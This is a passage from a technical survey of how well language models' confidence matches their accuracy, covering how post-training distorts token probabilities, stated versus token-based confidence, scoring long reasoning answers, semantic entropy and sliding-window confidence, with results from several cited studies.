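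Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, before it wrote anything, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. When the task was to supply the last word of a story, the predictions were far too low and the AUROC was 0.61. Adding that task and others to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.85. A learned confidence score like this therefore needs labelled data from its intended use, much as a temperature does.

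### What post-training does to answer probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to give preferred answers a higher reward, and the language model is adjusted to produce answers that get higher rewards.

Nothing in the reward has to favour calibrated probabilities. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to a model and B to the other 30%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

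0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is always to answer A. Under NLL, the loss used in ordinary pre-training, the best value of q would be 0.7. Training for reward can therefore improve a model's answers but leave its probabilities poorly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a model trained with RLHF. Its option probabilities looked badly overconfident, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. A single temperature works if the training has sharpened all the probabilities in the same way. For example, raising probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the power 2.5 and renormalising them gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original values. A temperature would not help if the training had made some wrong answers more probable than right ones. Kadavath and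 colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can undo.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Its average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after it, although scores on individual exams moved by several points in either direction.

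Calibration can also differ a great deal between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues later compared two kinds of post-training by testing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preference-optimized version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the argument about rewards, because imitation training uses NLL, a proper loss, and preference optimization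 does not. However, the result comes from one family of models, and the preference-optimized version also had more training than the fine-tuned one.

Post-training can also make confidence depend more on how a question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The chat model's answers varied more from one paraphrase to the next. The base model was already well calibrated on each phrasing, and combining its answers over several paraphrases hardly improved its calibration.

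Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give two more causes. First, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from the user. Second, most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, while abstaining scores 0. Developers who select models by these scores therefore favor models that guess.

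### Token probabilities and confidence stated in words

If post-training distorts the token probabilities, a user might instead ask the model how confident it is. Michael and colleagues did this with eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

The overconfidence was mostly on hard questions. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time. On easier science questions, it stated 92% confidence and was right 97% of the time. Its stated confidence changed much less than its accuracy.

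For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues also calculated the ECE of the option-letter probabilities. It was close to the ECE of the stated confidence and usually slightly higher. They warn that their prompts make this comparison unfair, because the models had to reason before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the answer was uncertain before the reasoning.

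Earlier studies disagreed about whether a model's answer probability or its stated confidence is the better signal, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement. The experiment tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B, on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence. The researchers then calculated the answer's length-normalised probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed.

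| Confidence measure | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The average ECE of the token probabilities was the same in both cases, although the probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 combinations, which of the two signals had the lower ECE depended on the prompt.

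Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess. A plausible reason is that a chat model tends to answer a question without this instruction in a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability. The change was at least as large in four bigger models (up to 72 billion parameters) and smaller in base models.

Judging correctness by exact match with a reference answer, instead of by a more lenient rule, also changed the difference in ECE between the two signals. The change was 0.18 when the model was given the bare question and less than 0.01 when it was given the original prompt.

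Multiple-choice questions gave steadier results. For four of the five models, changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE by less than 0.06, and the signal with the higher AUROC stayed the same. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference in ECE moved by 0.34 on science questions and 0.15 on MMLU. Even an option letter's probability can therefore depend heavily on the prompt, so a threshold or temperature should be set using the prompt that the system will use.

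Stated confidence also has weaknesses. When models rated answers supplied to them, their confidence in the reference answer was only 0.06 higher than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. Replacing one correct form of an answer with another raised confidence by 0.11.

Recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also give a narrow range of confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three such models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. High values were common even for wrong answers. They then trained one of the models with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. This lowered the ECE but did not improve the AUROC. Their explanation is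 that reinforcement learning only adjusts values that the model produces during training, and it almost never produced low ones. They propose teaching the model to give a wide range of values before reinforcement learning.

### What developers report

Recent model reports lack calibration results, although developers have the data to compute them. Most of the benchmarks in these reports already have a rule for judging whether an answer is correct, and a developer has the token probabilities or can ask the model for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result and want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

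Outside researchers cannalways get a model's token probabilities. Michael and colleagues planned to compare them for more models, but could not get usable ones for DeepSeek's models or any for OpenAI's o3. Users of such models can judge an answer's reliability only by the model's stated confidence and the agreement among repeated answers.

### A letter is not an answer

A model's probability for an option letter is conditional on one of the listed options being right. Suppose a model asked to name an inventor without options would give one name 60% of the time, a second name 8% and a third 2%. If a test offers only the second and third names, and the probabilities of their letters keep the same 4-to-1 ratio, the model's confidence in the second name is 0.8. That may be perfectly calibrated for the test, because the test rules out the first name. But it is a poor guide to how reliable the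 model would be if a user asked the question without options, since the model would usually give a name that the test left out.

Kadavath and colleagues removed this assumption by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not correct this. Comparing a few concrete options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

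P(True) is closer to what a user needs because it concerns an answer the model wrote itself. But it is still a probability over two letters in reply to a second question, and in the 2022 tests its values could be trusted only when the model was given solved examples of the same kind. A model that is well calibrated on a multiple-choice benchmark therefore still needs to be tested on its own answers, in the form users will receive them.

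## Confidence in long generated answers

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes several lines of working before the answer, and it computes a probability for every token. Anyone who wants a single confidence score has to choose which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities.

Confidence in a long answer can be measured by the arithmetic or geometric mean of its token probabilities, taken over the whole response or only the final result. Suppose a response has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.73, so a single improbable token lowers the geometric mean much more. This sensitivity helps if the token is a wrong number, but not if it is just an unusual choice of word.

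### Five models on arithmetic word problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares these four scores on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. The models wrote out their reasoning and then put the final number after a fixed marker so that a program could check it. The table gives the ECE for three of the models. For answer tokens it shows only the arithmetic mean, because the geometric mean gave nearly the same values.

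| Model and problems | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 |
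| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 |

The arithmetic mean of token probabilities over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probabilities of the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. The geometric mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer tokens in 13 of the 15.

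Answer tokens have probabilities close to 1 because the model only has to copy the result from its working, as it does when it gives an option letter after reasoning. When confidence is near 1 on every problem, the ECE is close to the error rate. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, both are 0.042.

Token probabilities over the course of a long response give some evidence of whether its final answer is right. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on GSM8K. The averages for right and wrong responses started out the same, since many responses open with similar phrases. Later, the average tended to rise in responses that ended with the right answer and fall in the others. They conclude that the signal comes from many small differences, not from any single token.

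However, the low ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K is partly a coincidence. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, mean confidence was 0.81 if the score was too high in every bin, which is likely when accuracy is so low. The score therefore stayed at roughly 0.8 while accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. An average token probability mostly reflects how predictable the text is, and on GSM8K it happened to be close to the accuracy.

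The Brier scores suggest that answer tokens are more useful than their ECE implies. Reporting a confidence of 0.824 for every GSM8K problem would give Llama-3.1-8B a Brier score of 0.145. The whole-response average does better, at 0.131, and the answer tokens do worse, at 0.167, but isotonic regression improves their score to 0.134. The answer tokens therefore help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and their main fault on GSM8K is that all their values are too high.

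Ma and colleagues also tested two scores that need extra passes through the model, P(True) and Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but only after they had used 100 labelled problems to choose a dropout rate for each model and problem set. For P(True), asking the true-or-false question directly after the original response instead of in a new prompt cut the extra tokens to process by 88%, and the ECE was the same or lower in 10 of the 15 combinations.

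### Corrections and how far they carry over

Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K and from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard. Platt scaling and temperature scaling also helped, though usually less. About 50 labelled problems were enough to improve calibration substantially.

Correcting overconfidence took fewer labelled problems on GSMHard than on the easier sets. The correction has to be fitted to errors, and among 50 random problems, Llama-3.1-8B would get about 33 wrong on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing samples that contain more errors. Such a sample would need weights, or the correction would be fitted to an error rate that is too high.

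A correction fitted to one set of problems can worsen calibration on another. The isotonic correction fitted to GSMHard raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355. Only about a third of the GSMHard answers with scores near 1 were right, so the correction maps such scores to low confidence, but most GSM8K answers with these scores are right. The correction fitted to GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413.

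A correction fitted to one model can make another model's calibration worse. An isotonic correction fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same problems from 0.166 to 0.624. This is probably because nearly all of Qwen3-4B's scores are almost exactly 1, so the correction maps Llama's slightly lower scores to low probabilities of being correct.

These results come from fairly small models and from problems with a single number as the answer. The prompts were short, without the long conversations or retrieved documents that are common in practice. The DeepSeek model in the test had learned to mark its answers in a different format, which Ma and colleagues think is the main reason for its low accuracy. Some of the answers counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

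A user who only has to decide which questions a model should answer can set a threshold instead of correcting the confidence. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They compute it for a set of labelled questions and choose a threshold that keeps a fixed share of them. For new questions above the threshold, the system replies "I don't know". The labelled questions also show how accurate the remaining answers will be:

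accuracy when answering = share of right answers kept × overall accuracy / share of questions answered

For example, if the model is right on half of all questions, and the threshold keeps 60% of the questions and 80% of the right answers, accuracy on the kept questions is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 67%. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form that also accounts for having a limited number of labelled questions. The proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the guarantee would not apply to a threshold chosen on GSM8K and used on GSMHard.

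The threshold needs only a good ranking, which perplexity often doesn't provide. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust perplexity with measurements from the model's internal layers. With this adjustment, 75% of the answers were right on average across six data sets.

### Adding up the wordings of an answer

In answers to factual questions, token probabilities also depend on wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. The most probable string has a probability of 0.5, but the most probable meaning, that the capital is Paris, has a probability of 0.8.

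Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning instead of the string. It takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

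In the example, the entropy of the three strings is 1.03 and the semantic entropy is 0.50. If the three answers were "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", with the same probabilities, both values would be 1.03. Only the semantic entropy changes, because the model now spreads its probability over three cities.

Semantic entropy can rank answers, but a value of 0.50 is not a probability like the 0.8 for "Paris", so it can't be compared with how often answers are correct. A low semantic entropy also doesn't rule out a mistake. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives the measure as aleatoric uncertainty, which is the entropy of one given model's predictions. If that model answers "Lyon" every time, its semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

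The share of sampled answers with the same meaning is less certain when there are few samples. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent this share by a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution has a mean of 0.8 whether 8 of 10 answers agree or 80 of 100 do, but it is much narrower with 100 answers. The researchers correct the mean with Platt scaling and then have a language model rewrite the answer with a matching phrase, such as "probably".

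### When the probabilities of meanings are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a language model's probabilities for whole meanings should be calibrated, even though training rewards the model for predicting the next token. They extend an argument that Błasiok and colleagues made for classifiers. If a model is overconfident in the most common meaning among its answers, making every string with that meaning less probable would lower the negative log-likelihood, so training should already have made that change.

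A language model produces its answer token by token, which makes calibration difficult. An answer that names Paris may begin with "The", so to make such answers less probable, the model has to adjust its probabilities from that first token on. It can do this only if it can already compute how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when given a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

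They tested this in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that had the most common meaning.

| Kind of model | Phrase or sentence | After reasoning, on mathematics |
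|---|---|---|
| Base model | nearly always well calibrated | underconfident |
| After post-training | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

The underconfidence after reasoning arises because the wrong draws are spread over many different answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when its share is modest. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 reach many different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its share, which serves as the confidence, is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% while average confidence is about 60%.

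In another experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems before the model wrote anything. Models tended to be better calibrated when their add-ons made better predictions. This supports the explanation, but only for one family of models and one set of problems. The theory is also incomplete, since only the link between calibration and the loss has a full proof.

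The good results for base models are weak evidence about today's reasoning models, which are post-trained and reason at length before answering. According to Mattei and Loureiro, researchers have tried to restore the calibration of such models with temperature scaling, which again requires labelled data. The explanation also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions are about common misconceptions.

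### Weak stretches in the reasoning

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short passage in which the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look at windows of tokens. Their aim is to choose among many attempts at the same problem. For each position, they take the k most probable tokens and compute

token confidence = −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_k) / k

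Token confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very negative log probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. Token confidence has no upper limit, so it is not a probability.

Fu and colleagues average token confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. Suppose a solution of 20,480 tokens has a token confidence of 15 everywhere except in one window, where it is 10. The overall average is still 14.5, but the lowest window averages 10. Fu and colleagues score each solution by the average confidence of its lowest window, its lowest 10% of windows, or its final 2,048 tokens.

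They then keep the highest-scoring attempts and take a vote among their answers, giving more weight to higher scores. The table shows some results for competition mathematics. Its last column uses the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence at the end.

| Model and competition | One attempt | Vote of 512 attempts | Vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
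| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Selecting the top 10% this way was more accurate than the ordinary vote in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and less accurate in the other 3. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the 4-point drop for GPT-OSS-120B amounts to about one problem, and the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B to about four.

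Stopping attempts early based on their lowest window score can also save computation. Fu and colleagues let 16 attempts run to the end, set a threshold from their scores, and stopped any later attempt as soon as a window scored below it. Together with a rule that ended sampling once the attempts agreed, this reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that confidence in the lowest window may mostly reflect the length of a solution. She drew 16 solutions to each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

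| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Shortest solution first | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Shorter solutions are more often right, and longer ones have more chances to contain a window of low confidence. Similarly, the lowest of ten dice averages 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the lower of two. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect because token confidence drifts slowly. It nearly would if confidence varied at random from one token to the next. As competition solutions grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in their lowest window fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same solutions, the drop was only 0.15.

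She also examined words like "wait", which Fu and colleagues had linked to errors. Token confidence dropped sharply at these words and recovered within about 50 tokens, but the drop looked the same in right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words. Stopping weak solutions early had no advantage over drawing fewer solutions. With half the full compute, the best stopping rule gave correct answers to 88.4% of the competition problems, compared with 90.0% for drawing fewer solutions.

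Mallappa's results show that a test of window scores needs solution length as a baseline. They don't refute the gains in the earlier study, which used larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of her competition problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare, and three quarters of the GSM8K solutions were shorter than a single window.

Neither study measured calibration. To use a window score as a probability of being right, one would first have to fit a correction such as isotonic regression. Ma and colleagues suggest this for further research.

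### Access to token probabilities

All scores based on token probabilities depend on what a model's provider returns. With open-weight models, users can compute the probabilities and scores themselves. Ma and colleagues studied only these models because they needed token probabilities and control over dropout. Commercial services have been less consistent in what they return, as Michael and colleagues found with GPT-4o and o3.

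The five tokens per position obtained for GPT-4o are fewer than the 20 that Mallappa used throughout the reasoning. If a service hides the reasoning and returns probabilities only for the visible answer, the user sees probabilities only for the tokens that were the most overconfident in the tests on word problems.

Counting how many sampled answers share a meaning works even without token probabilities, but it requires many samples. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 per question in their experiments. They also needed a second language model to group the longer answers by meaning, and any mistake in the grouping changes the confidence.
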